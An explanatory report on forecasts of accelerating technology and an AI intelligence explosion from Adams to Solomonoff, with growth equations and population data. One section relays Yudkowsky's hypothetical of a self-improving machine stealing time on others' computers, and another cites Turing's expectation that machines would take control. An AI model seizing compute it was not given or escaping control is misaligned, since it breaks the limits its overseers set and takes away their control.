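# Forecasts of accelerating technology and the singularity before the AI-risk arguments

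## What was being forecast, and the two expectations to keep apart

Between 1960 and the early 2000s, scientists, science-fiction writers and futurists predicted that technological change would speed up enough to end human life in its familiar form. Many of them called this break a singularity. Several were transhumanists, who believe humanity should use technology to overcome its biological limits. Many of the forecasters looked forward to what they predicted.

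Forecasters predicted different things. Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine meanings of the term in use, from accelerating growth to a horizon beyond which prediction fails. He warned that writers often conflate developments that would probably, but not necessarily, happen in parallel. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguished a loose sense, in which ever faster change has unpredictable consequences, from a very strict one, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. He preferred to use the term for the "intelligence explosion" that the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965, in which machines design better machines, which then design still better ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, sorted the same ideas into three schools in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007).

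Many of these accounts involve a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than the best human minds in nearly all fields. Chalmers requires a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. But a superintelligence need not be a machine. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Amnon Eden (2016) treats intelligence amplification, in which technology raises human intelligence, as a separate scenario with its own hopes and risks.

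### Either expectation without the other

Broad acceleration is the expectation that technology as a whole, including medicine, energy, materials and computing, will change faster and faster, whatever the cause. An AI takeoff is a rapid rise in capability that begins when AI does much of the work of improving AI. Someone who expects a takeoff may expect fairly little technological progress before it begins and a great deal afterward.

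Yudkowsky takes the second attitude. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) writes that the intelligence explosion is "not the same thesis" as a general economic or technological speedup. In one scenario he sketches, the first machine able to keep improving itself rewrites its own software, or buys or steals time on other people's computers, and so improves a great deal before anyone has to build a new chip factory. This scenario doesn't require earlier decades of faster medical progress or cheaper energy. It doesn't even depend on Moore's law, the observed regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip (people also use the name loosely for the falling cost of computing). In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky called Moore's law "a red herring" and denied that anyone could use it to forecast when AI would arrive.

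One can go further and deny that technology in general is advancing much. The investor Peter Thiel told UnHerd that computers and the internet had kept improving while there had been "limited progress in the world of atoms". Thiel does not draw a forecast of AI takeoff from this complaint about stagnation, but someone who agreed with all of it could still expect a takeoff, since computing is the one field he exempts.

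General progress and a takeoff can occur together. General progress could supply the computers that a takeoff needs, and a takeoff could then speed up medicine and everything else. But evidence for one is still weak evidence for the other. A chart of rising energy use does not show whether a machine that is good at research would improve its successor by enough to keep the process going, and a few decades of disappointing progress in aviation are not evidence against a takeoff.

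Machines could seem to overtake people abruptly even if progress did not accelerate and no machine improved another. Sandberg describes a simple model in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises in a straight line, a + b·t, from a very low start. People notice differences near the human level far more readily than differences below it, so to them the machines would seem to stand still for years and then shoot past.

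### Henry Adams's law of acceleration

The expectation of broad acceleration is much older than the computer. The American historian Henry Adams set out a version in *A Law of Acceleration*, a chapter of his autobiography dated 1904. Adams proposed to measure the progress of society by coal. By his rough figures, the world's power from coal had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. Part of this growth came from better engines, which drew three or four times as much power from a ton of coal by the end of the period. The tonnage alone must have doubled only every fourteen years or so. He checked the ten-year rate against ocean steamers. A passenger in 1905 could hire 30,000 horsepower for the crossing. Halving that every ten years gives 234 horsepower in 1835, which Adams thought accurate enough for his purposes.

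A steady ten-year doubling means a constant percentage rate of growth. Adams introduces the stronger kind of acceleration, in which the doubling time itself shrinks, only by supposing a doubling time of twenty-five or fifty years for the eighteenth century. He had no figures for that period and admitted as much, writing that "theory may assume what it likes".

Adams predicted that any American alive in 2000 would control "unlimited power" and think in complexities that no earlier mind could have imagined. He attributed the change to new sources of power (electricity, chemistry, radium) and to the growing number of people seeking more, from a few hundred at most in 1838 to many thousands in 1905. He expected these forces to re-educate the human mind, but did not expect anyone to build another kind of mind. The prediction of unlimited power had not come true by 2000, when Americans still paid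 for fuel and electricity by the amount they used.

Adams later tried to date the culmination. In an essay of January 1909, included in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, he divided history into phases, each lasting the square root of the one before. He gave the mechanical phase 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. An electric phase would then last about seventeen and a half years, until 1917, and an "ethereal" phase about four more, bringing thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted another century, the limit would move to about 2025. Both dates have passed. The method was also unsound, because the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. Had Adams counted in months, the mechanical phase would have lasted 3,600 months and the electric phase 60, and thought would have reached its limit in 1905 instead of 1921.

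### Von Neumann's "essential singularity"

The word "singularity" came into the subject through an obituary of John von Neumann, a Hungarian-born mathematician who worked on quantum theory, game theory and early computing and died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in the way people live. Ulam wrote that these gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in the form we know.

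Later writers have relied heavily on this one sentence. Eden, for instance, writes that von Neumann forecast the arrival of the singularity, which is more than Ulam reported. The sentence is Ulam's paraphrase of a conversation, and he does not make clear which of the two men held the view or how firmly. He gives no date for the conversation or the singularity, no growth rate and no cause. He does report that technology and ways of life were changing ever faster, and that this seemed to lead towards a break.

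Ulam also does not mention machine intelligence, although the same article covers von Neumann's late work on computing, automata and the nervous system. Eden holds that all careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of this century combine acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Ulam's sentence includes acceleration and discontinuity but not superintelligence.

It is unclear how much to read into Ulam's exact words. In a letter to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) described his first draft as hasty and uncorrected, though he still had time to revise it. But "essential singularity" is a mathematical term that both men knew. It means a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, rather than simply rising to infinity. If Ulam meant the term at all strictly, it fits unpredictability better than speed.

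Von Neumann's own published views suggest a concern with technology in general. *Can we survive technology?* (von Neumann, 1955), published in the magazine *Fortune* two years before his death, discusses the dangers of rapid technical advance. A reader's summary in the online discussion *Can we survive technology by von Neumann* lists cheap energy, automation, communication, transport and deliberate control of the climate among his topics. According to the summary, he began from the claim that the Industrial Revolution had made the world smaller, so that troubles nations once contained now reached the whole globe. He also expected nuclear fusion and the transmutation of elements to be much more practical than they have turned out to be.

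### Three kinds of accelerating growth

Neither Adams nor Ulam wrote down an equation. Many later forecasters did, or relied on one without writing it down, and their dates depend heavily on which curve they assumed. A single family of equations covers most of the cases:

dx/dt = k·x^r

Here x is whatever the forecaster measures, such as population, output or computing speed, and k is a positive constant. The exponent r sets how strongly the present level of x feeds back into its own growth.

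At r = 1, growth is proportional to size and therefore exponential. The solution is x = x₀·e^(kt), where x₀ is the starting value, and x doubles every (ln 2)/k years for as long as the equation holds. Exponential growth can be slow. A savings account at 1 percent interest grows exponentially, as CITP, Princeton University's technology-policy centre, points out, but it takes about seventy years to double. Moore's law is also exponential, with a much shorter doubling time, which the AI researcher Toby Walsh puts at two years since 1975 in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016).

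When r = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, because when x doubles, its rate of increase quadruples while the distance to the next doubling only doubles. If the first doubling takes 100 years, the second takes 50, the third 25, and the infinite series adds up to 200 years. The solution, x = x₀/(1 − k·x₀·t), reaches 2x₀ at t = 1/(2k·x₀) and infinity at twice that time. This is hyperbolic growth, which any r above 1 produces. When r is close to 1, x takes much longer to reach infinity, almost 1,500 years with r = 1.1 and the same first doubling of 100 years.

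Double exponential growth falls between the two. The growth rate grows exponentially, so doubling times keep shrinking, but too slowly for the quantity to become infinite in finite time. No value of r produces this kind of growth. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, obtains it by replacing x^r with x·log x, which for large x grows faster than x but more slowly than any higher power of x.

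The table shows how many years a quantity needs to reach various multiples of its starting value when the first doubling takes 100 years. In the double exponential row, the growth rate doubles every century.

| Growth law | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times | 16 times | 1,024 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (r = 1) | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Double exponential | 100 | 158 | 200 | 232 | 346 |
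| Hyperbolic (r = 2) | 100 | 150 | 175 | 187.5 | 199.8 |

The curves are still close together after 150 years, when the quantity has grown by a factor of 2.8, 3.6 or 4, so a forecaster with rough historical data could easily pick the wrong law. Only the hyperbola gives a date. Adams's square roots do not give one either. Repeated square roots of 300 approach 1, so his phases would go on indefinitely at about a year each. He got 1921 as the limit only because he ended the list with the ethereal phase.

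Whether growth is exponential also depends on the scale used to measure it. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose progress is roughly linear in Elo ratings (the standard measure of playing strength) but exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. A claim that intelligence will grow exponentially therefore means little without specified units. A rise to infinity at a finite date is less sensitive to the choice of scale, since the logarithm of the quantity goes to infinity on the same date.

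### When a formula reaches infinity

Ord doubts that anyone working on such models believes the measured quantity will become infinite. In the r = 2 example, the twentieth doubling would take about 100 minutes, and no mine, factory or school works that fast. The equation assumes that every gain feeds back into growth at once. Real feedback comes in rounds, because someone has to design the machine, build it and put it to work. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date. If each round also adds a finite amount, x stays finite.

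So the formula must fail before the date at which it reaches infinity. Something its author left out, such as a shortage of materials or the time it takes to raise a child, has to limit growth before then. Physicists interpret the infinities in their own models the same way. Sandberg quotes a similar view from work on population and economic growth, where such points "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime".

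Sandberg argues that a hyperbola may describe present and near-future growth accurately even if it breaks down later, so it would be a mistake to reject the formula just because it reaches infinity, as some growth economists do. Exponential growth cannot last for ever either. Even a civilisation spreading through space at the speed of light gains volume only as the cube of time, which any exponential eventually exceeds. The exponential formula just doesn't give a date by which it must fail. After either curve breaks down, there could be a plateau, a collapse or a long stretch of steadier growth, and the fitted formula can't be used to predict which.

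## Von Foerster's population curve and its date in November 2026

The most famous hyperbola in this literature describes the human population. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated in *Doomsday*, a five-page paper in *Science*, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian-American physicist at the University of Illinois who worked on cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in machines and living things. He and his co-authors expected growth to speed up because people cooperate, and they did not forecast any new machine.

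### How cooperation produces a hyperbola

A population with unlimited food and no enemies grows according to dN/dt = a·N, where N is the number of individuals and a is births minus deaths per head. Biologists often assume that a falls as N rises, since crowded animals compete for food and predators find them more easily. The population then levels off, following an S-shaped curve that fits fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes reasonably well.

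Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people are different because they can communicate. Animals that can't communicate well enough have to compete, and one animal's gain is nearly always another's loss. People can form coalitions, until in the extreme case all of humanity plays as one side against nature. A bigger coalition is better at removing dangers and improving living conditions, so a should rise with N. The authors had little direct evidence for this beyond the growth of societies, cities and mass communication. They put it forward as a hypothesis to check against the data:

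a = a₀·N^(1/k)

Here a₀ and k are constants to estimate (this k is an exponent, unlike the k in the general growth equation above). Substituting gives dN/dt = a₀·N^(1 + 1/k), which is hyperbolic growth with r = 1 + 1/k. The solution is easiest to see from the quantity N^(−1/k), which falls at the constant rate a₀/k and so reaches zero on some date t₀. Before then N^(−1/k) = (a₀/k)·(t₀ − t), and therefore

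N = K/(t₀ − t)^k, where K = (k/a₀)^k

At t₀ the population is infinite, and the authors named this date "doomsday". The growth rate per head is k/(t₀ − t). If k is close to 1, the population always doubles in about half the time left. (The authors printed a factor of 0.445 instead of a half, but their own equation gives 0.50.)

### The fit, the date and the joke

The authors collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ almost to 1958, after discarding some that seemed to be copies of others. A least-squares fit gave these values:

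- t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years
- K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹
- k = 0.990 ± 0.009

The curve typically differed from the estimates by about 7 percent. Because k is so close to 1, r is 2.01, which means growth per head was almost exactly proportional to population.

A date 0.87 of the way through the year falls in mid-November, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who calls the exact day a joke and points to the margin of error of five and a half years either way. With that margin, doomsday could fall anywhere from the spring of 2021 to the spring of 2032.

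The paper contains other jokes. Von Foerster and his colleagues ran the curve backwards and found about 200,000 people a million years ago and a single "Adam" 200 billion years ago, long before any astronomer's date for the start of the universe. They also argued seriously for population control. Optimists of the time held that technology would always feed a growing population, and pessimists expected famine. Von Foerster and his colleagues agreed with the optimists about food, and concluded that our descendants would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". They wanted a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism for holding the population steady, and calculated that this meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family. They listed heavy taxes on larger families among the means that others had suggested.

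According to Time's 1960 report *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*, von Foerster did not really believe that the population would become infinite. Rocha (2026), who had discussed the paper with him, similarly describes it in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* as a tongue-in-cheek way of urging people to curb population growth before the planet's limits did. The historian Alan MacEachern (2026) writes in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* that newspapers and magazines around the world discussed the article.

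### The curve against the actual population

The table compares the 1960 formula with the actual population. The economist Michael Kremer compiled the actual figures up to 1990 in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993).

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
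| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |

For thirty years the world had more people than the formula predicted. In *Papers on World Population*, Umpleby's list of follow-ups includes a 1975 note in *Science*, "Is Doomsday on Target?", and his own from 1987, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula began to falter only around 1993. This fits the table, where the two columns cross at about that time.

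Growth rates fell below the curve before the totals did. In the 1960s the population grew by 2.0 percent a year, against 1.6 percent on the curve. In the 1970s both figures were about 1.9 percent. In the 1980s the population grew by 1.8 percent a year, against 2.4 percent on the curve. Growth had therefore already fallen behind when Umpleby published his note, but because of the faster growth in earlier decades, the totals did not show the change until more than ten years later.

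On 13 November 2026 the world had about 8.3 billion people, an estimate that adds roughly 70 million a year, the recent pace, to the World Bank's count of 8.06 billion for mid-2023. The forecast is wrong even allowing for its margin of error of five and a half years. If doomsday were due in the spring of 2032 and the other constants stayed the same, the formula would still give 33 billion people for November 2026.

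### How much of history the hyperbola describes

The physicist Victor Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, repeated the exercise with population estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He found that no single hyperbola fits them all. Until about 3000 BCE the population grew roughly exponentially, multiplying by 2.7 about every 2,800 years. Growth then accelerated slowly, along a curve that would reach infinity in 3130. Around 1700 the population switched to a much steeper path. Yakovenko fits the period from then until 2000 with a hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2030, close to the 2026 date predicted in 1960. He attributes the switch to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, and finds that atmospheric carbon dioxide rose linearly with population over the same three centuries.

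If Yakovenko is right, the date in the 1960 paper depended far more on the last few centuries of data than von Foerster and his coauthors supposed. They had claimed that Elizabeth I, given their equation and the evidence available in her day, could have predicted doomsday to within 110 years. By Yakovenko's fit, someone extrapolating in 1700 would have put the date eleven centuries too late, because the curve up to then showed no sign of the coming change.

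Yakovenko dates the end of hyperbolic growth to the years after 2000. He plots 1/N, which falls in a straight line if growth is hyperbolic with k = 1, and finds that the points bend away from the line in this century. But taking reciprocals makes differences between large populations look small. With his constants, the pure hyperbola gives 3.8 billion people in 1960 and 8.8 billion in 2000, while the actual populations were about 3.0 and 6.1 billion. Growth rates are a better guide, and by that measure hyperbolic growth ended in the 1970s or early 1980s.

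His explanation is that growth had reached a natural limit. On a hyperbola, the characteristic time of growth shrinks as the curve nears its end date. It was 300 years three centuries ago and is less than a lifetime today, and he argues that a human population cannot keep accelerating on a scale shorter than a human life. This is a good reason to expect the curve to fail, since by 2020 the curve required growth of 14 percent a year, more than any birth rate could produce. But the limit doesn't explain why growth slowed when it did, at about 2 percent a year, a rate people could easily have exceeded. Cohen's explanation to Gibbs was that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. In many countries families have shrunk to about the size von Foerster asked for, or below it, largely by the parents' own choice.

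Yakovenko also replaces the infinity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a decline. The United Nations expects the peak in the mid-2080s. Recent data already cast doubt on his version, since the population has probably passed 8.23 billion and his formula gives growth of only 0.3 percent a year at the end of 2026, about a third of the recent pace. He allows that the decline could come a decade or two late.

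### A later date from similar data

Other researchers got different dates from much the same data. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette (2001) found that population, world output and stock-market indices were all compatible with a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years. They interpreted the date as marking an abrupt change of regime, and thought the transition might already have begun, since population growth had peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1970.

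The date is less certain than the ten-year margin suggests. When Johansen and Sornette fitted a simple power law to population and let the date vary, they got 2078. Fixing the date at 2030, 2040 or 2050 also gave acceptable fits, with a different exponent each time, because a later date and a steeper curve compensate for each other. They narrowed the range by adding oscillations that become more frequent as the date approaches. The extra terms match the ups and downs of the record more closely, but adding adjustable parameters would improve the fit anyway.

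This forecast is also hard to disprove, because faster growth would fit an approaching singularity and slower growth would fit a transition already under way. The slowdown since 1970 is therefore weak evidence for a special date in the middle of this century.

### Kremer's theory: people produce ideas, and ideas feed people

Von Foerster and colleagues never specified how a larger coalition raises growth. Kremer supplied a mechanism. An idea, such as a plough design, takes the same effort to invent whether a hundred people use it or a hundred million. If everyone has the same chance of inventing something, a population twice as large will produce twice as many ideas, and everyone can use all of them.

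His simplest model has three steps. In it, L is the number of people, A is the level of technology, and a prime marks the rate of change over time.

1. Land is fixed, so output is Y = A·L^α, with α between 0 and 1. Output per person is A·L^(α−1), which falls as more people share the land.
2. Following Malthus, Kremer assumes that the population grows whenever output per person is above some constant level ȳ and shrinks whenever it is below. If this adjustment is quick, L = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α)), and so L'/L = (A'/A)/(1 − α). With α = 2/3, technology that is 1 percent better supports about 3 percent more people.
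3. Each person adds to technology at the same proportional rate g, so A'/A = g·L.

Putting the third equation into the second gives L'/L = g·L/(1 − α), or

L' = [g/(1 − α)]·L²

This is the hyperbola with r = 2. Better technology supports more people, and more people improve technology faster. The exponent depends on the assumptions. If each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, growth per head rises with L^α and r is about 1.67, so growth is still hyperbolic.

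Kremer tested the prediction on population estimates going back a million years. He compared the growth rate in each period with the population at its start. Each additional billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more growth a year, close to the 0.55 implied by the constants from 1960. The acceleration also began long before industrialization. Growth averaged less than 0.001 percent a year before 10,000 BCE, 0.037 percent from then to the year 1, and 0.073 percent from the year 1 to 1600.

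But several mechanisms could produce this pattern, so a good fit to L' ∝ L² cannot show which one did. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) derives a similar curve from the number of possible pairs of people, which also grows with the square of the population, and Yakovenko derives one from people and fossil fuels.

Kremer's second test concerns ideas more directly. At the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BCE, rising seas separated the Old World from the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If technology comes from people, the larger regions, which presumably started with more people, should have advanced faster. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology and about 4.9 people per square kilometre. The Americas came next with 0.36, then Australia with 0.026. The Tasmanians had neither boomerangs nor polished stone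 tools, and the last people on Flinders Island had died out. Kremer puts the probability that technology would follow the order of land area by chance at 1 in 120.

The ranking is striking, but it covers only five places, which differed in climate, crops and animals as well as in size. The numbers fit less well than the order. To reproduce the Old World's density, the feedback in the model must be about six times as strong as in the world population data, and even then the model gives the Americas only a sixth of their estimated density.

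Other evidence supports the Malthusian step, in which gains in output lead to a larger population. The economists Ashraf and Galor compared countries between the years 1 and 1500 and found that better technology and more productive land raised population density but had no significant effect on living standards.

Kremer also explained why the loop would end, without appealing to overcrowding. As technology improves faster, the population eventually can't grow quickly enough to absorb the gains, so income per person begins to rise. At low incomes, extra money lets more children survive, but at high incomes parents have fewer children because their time is worth more and they spend longer on education. The population growth rate then falls, and the population never reaches infinity. This accounts for the slowdown much better than Yakovenko's limit does, though by 1993 Kremer already had twenty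 years of slower growth to look back on.

### Could AI restart the loop?

The blogger Scott Alexander applied this reasoning to AI in a 2019 essay (audio reading in SSC Podcast, 2019). He labelled it "very speculative" and credited most of its good ideas to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Alexander argues that growth stopped following the hyperbola around 1960 because greater wealth no longer led to a larger population. For most of history, wealth bought food, food supported more people, and more people had more ideas. Rich societies can still pay for longer education, but they don't have more children as they get richer. But if AI systems could do research, money could again buy more researchers, and the old acceleration would resume.

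In this report's terms, this is a forecast of broad acceleration caused by AI. The machines only need to be good enough at research in general and cheap enough for a richer world to build more of them; they don't have to be more intelligent than people or improve their own design.

The part about the past is partly right. Birth rates did fall as incomes rose, and Kremer's theory links the two. But the population could not have followed the curve for much longer anyway, because the curve required growth of 3.7 percent a year by 2000 and four times that rate by 2020. Smaller families ended the trend a few decades before biological limits would have.

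Smaller families alone also don't explain why technology stopped accelerating. In Kremer's simplest model, the growth rate of technology depends on the size of the population, which has grown from 3 billion in 1960 to more than 8 billion. Technology should therefore be improving nearly three times as fast as in 1960, even with low birth rates. Kremer already faced this difficulty in 1993, because the economist Charles Jones had pointed out that productivity growth had been flat or falling since the Second World War. The usual explanation is that each further percentage gain in technology takes more research than the last.

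Kremer includes this effect in a more general equation, A' = g·L^ψ·A^φ. The exponent ψ measures how much additional researchers help, and φ measures how much existing technology helps. A value of φ below 1 means that proportional gains become harder to find. He estimated ψ = 6/5 and φ = 2/5 from modern growth rates and the long population record. With a fixed number of researchers, A' is proportional to A^0.4, so the percentage growth rate falls as technology improves.

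Now suppose that machines do all the research and their number rises in step with A, because a richer world buys more of them. A' becomes proportional to A^(ψ+φ), or A^1.6, so growth is hyperbolic and Alexander's loop works with Kremer's numbers. In general, the loop requires ψ + φ to be greater than 1. If the difficulty of finding ideas rises quickly enough, or if additional researchers mostly duplicate each other's work, the sum falls below 1 and hyperbolic growth would not return even with an unlimited supply of machine researchers.

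Kremer's values may not carry over to machines. He estimated them by assuming that the human loop had followed the hyperbola, so they can't serve as independent evidence that a machine loop would. The calculation also assumes that machines replace people in every part of research. If some step, such as running clinical trials, still needs people, progress will depend on how many people can do it. But a machine researcher doesn't take twenty years to raise, so the limit Yakovenko derives from the human life span would not apply. The delays would come from building chip factories and power stations.

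## Good and Solomonoff: machines that speed up the design of machines

Two much older forecasts of an AI takeoff contained versions of Scott Alexander's idea of replacing human researchers with machines. In 1965 I. J. Good argued that machines able to design machines would soon leave human intelligence far behind. Twenty years later the American researcher Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the mathematics of learning from data, wrote equations for a similar feedback loop and obtained a finite date.

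### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His argument takes one paragraph. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses people at every intellectual activity.
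3. It can therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines are better designers still, so the process repeats.

Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. He never stated the fourth step, but *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that it is implicit in his conclusion.

The first three steps are hard to dispute once someone has built the machine. People designed it, so a much better designer with similar time and money should be able to improve on it. The weakness is in the repetition, because Good assumed, without establishing it, that each machine would improve on the last by enough to produce an explosion. If each gain were half the size of the one before, the total gain would never exceed twice the first, however many machines followed.

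He gave no growth curve either. In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), he used "explosive" to mean "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". Exponential growth with a short enough doubling time would fit that description.

Good's argument, like Yudkowsky's later version, doesn't require technology in general to accelerate first. Good did expect large advances in computer hardware, and he was sure that big computers would run at a billion pulses per second by 1980, a speed that processors reached around 2000. But such advances affect when someone can afford the first machine, and the argument is about what happens after that machine is built.

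Good took the most trouble over the objection about cost. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be a waste of money, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the price. His 1962 essay has a similar progression, also offered as a guess. The hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. One with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times more, and a "baby Newton" only a small percentage more than that.

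He also considered whether machine intelligence might have a ceiling, and thought it probably did not. He suggested that human brains may have stopped growing for anatomical reasons, such as the difficulty of carrying a larger head, which do not apply to machines. If there was a ceiling, he put his hopes in specially bred men and women, a biological form of intelligence amplification.

### His dates and his proviso

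In 1962 Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. By 1965 he was more cautious, calling it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did. He did better on the design. He expected a very large artificial neural network with high linguistic ability, educated partly by positive and negative reinforcement, and that is a fair description of the leading AI systems of 2026. (He also suggested connecting the artificial neurons by miniature radio, which engineers have not needed.)

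Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Quotations often leave out the proviso. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper, for example, ends the passage just before it. In an earlier report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), Good had written that the explosion might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving people. The mathematician Alan Turing had been more pessimistic in 1951, saying that thinking machines would soon outstrip us and that at some stage we should expect them to take control (quoted in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity*, 2012).

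Good's 1965 paper nevertheless opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He put its value at a "megakeynes", a million times one estimate of what the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth to the world, but added that the value might be negative because the human race might become redundant. He didn't explain how to make a machine docile. His proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to control it leaves part of that work to the machine, which would already have to be fairly docile to do it honestly.

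### Solomonoff's milestones

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, divided the path to such machines into seven milestones, the first of them already past.

| Milestone | What it is | When Solomonoff expected it |
|---|---|---|
| A | The Dartmouth summer meeting that began modern AI research | 1956 |
| B | A general theory of problem solving, including creative work | 1 to 50 years from 1985, with 2 to 25 much more likely |
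| C | A machine that can usefully work on improving itself | Perhaps 5 or 10 years after B |
| D | A machine that can read almost any English text and use what it has read | Perhaps 5 or 10 years after B |
| E | A machine near human level at solving problems in the fields it was designed for | A few years after C and D |
| F | A machine with about the capacity of the whole computer science community | Not much more than 10 years after E |
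| G | A machine with many times that capacity | About 11 years after the hardware for F costs $100 million |

He considered milestone B the main bottleneck. Too few people were working on general theory, and the commercial success of expert systems, programs that apply many hand-written rules about one subject, was drawing graduate students away from it. He had little evidence that milestone C was close. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had failed to get their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods, and Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which did well in several other areas, had not found good rules of thumb for itself.

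The milestones have not come in this order. Language models can now read almost any English text, and they learned to do so from examples, as Solomonoff thought they would have to. As Ord notes, AI systems also write code and run experiments to help develop their successors. This is at least a partial version of milestone C. But no general theory of problem solving like the one Solomonoff had in mind came before these advances.

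### How two equations give a finite date

To estimate the time from F to G, Solomonoff wrote down two equations:

dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both are measured relative to their starting values, so the human community at the start counts as 1. R is annual spending on machine researchers, where R = 1 is enough to buy machines equal to the whole human community at the starting price. The first equation relates this spending to the number of researchers. In the second, researchers make computers cheaper at a proportional rate that rises with their number. Solomonoff assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years with human researchers alone, which makes A equal to (ln 2)/4, or 0.1733. With a community of size c, it halves every 4/c years.

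The second equation is the same as dx/dt = A·c·x. Dividing the first by this removes time:

dc/dx = R/(A·c), or A·c·dc = R·dx

Integrating both sides from the start, where c and x are both 1, gives

A(c² − 1)/2 = R(x − 1)

so that R·x = A(c² − 1)/2 + R. The left side is dc/dt, and therefore

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

When c is large, the c² term dominates and growth is hyperbolic with r = 2, the same exponent as in Kremer's simplest model. Any positive R gives a date on which c becomes infinite. Solomonoff calculated that reaching it would take 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 for R = 0.1 and 21.51 for R = 0.01. Solving the equation again gives about 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4 years, so his arithmetic was slightly off. Spending a hundredth as much money makes the wait less than five times as long, because the human researchers keep making computers cheaper in the meantime.

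With R = 0.1, the case he used for his forecast, growth looks like this:

| Years from start | Research community, c | Computing per dollar, x | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 years |
| 5.3 | 2 | 3.6 | 2 years |
| 9.8 | 10 | 87 | 5 months |
| 10.9 | 100 | 8,700 | 2 weeks |
| 11.0 | infinite | infinite | none |

Solomonoff did not believe the infinity in the last row. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down, and he identified the continuing fall in the cost of computing as the critical assumption. He said that several known technologies could sustain the fall for a few more orders of magnitude, but that beyond those there was only "a faith based on performance of the past". He still thought it very likely that c would grow at least a hundredfold within the 11 years.

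That confidence is hard to justify from the equations. After ten years c has reached only about 12. The rest of the hundredfold growth comes in the next eleven months, as the time for costs to halve falls from four months to two weeks. Someone would have to design, manufacture and install a new generation of hardware within each halving time.

Good's machines become more intelligent, whereas the machines in Solomonoff's equations become cheaper and more numerous. At c = 100 there are a hundred times as many researchers, but they are not necessarily more intelligent. Ord calls this kind of growth a "labour explosion" and regards it as a lower bound, since the same researchers could also work on making machines more intelligent.

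### From ten million dollars to 2036

Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, more than enough to match the few thousand people he thought were responsible for progress in computer science, would have cost $100 billion. If costs halved every four years, they would fall by a factor of about a thousand in forty years, and the ten thousand machines would cost about $100 million in 2025. If someone then spent $10 million a year on them, R would be 0.1 and the infinity point would come about 11 years later, in 2036.

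This date depends on hardware alone. It holds only if someone knows by 2025 how to make the hardware think, which by Solomonoff's intervals requires the general theory by the mid-2010s at the latest. His likelier range for the theory, 1987 to 2010, meets that deadline, but his full range runs to 2035. A theory found in 2035 would put the first human-level machine in the 2040s.

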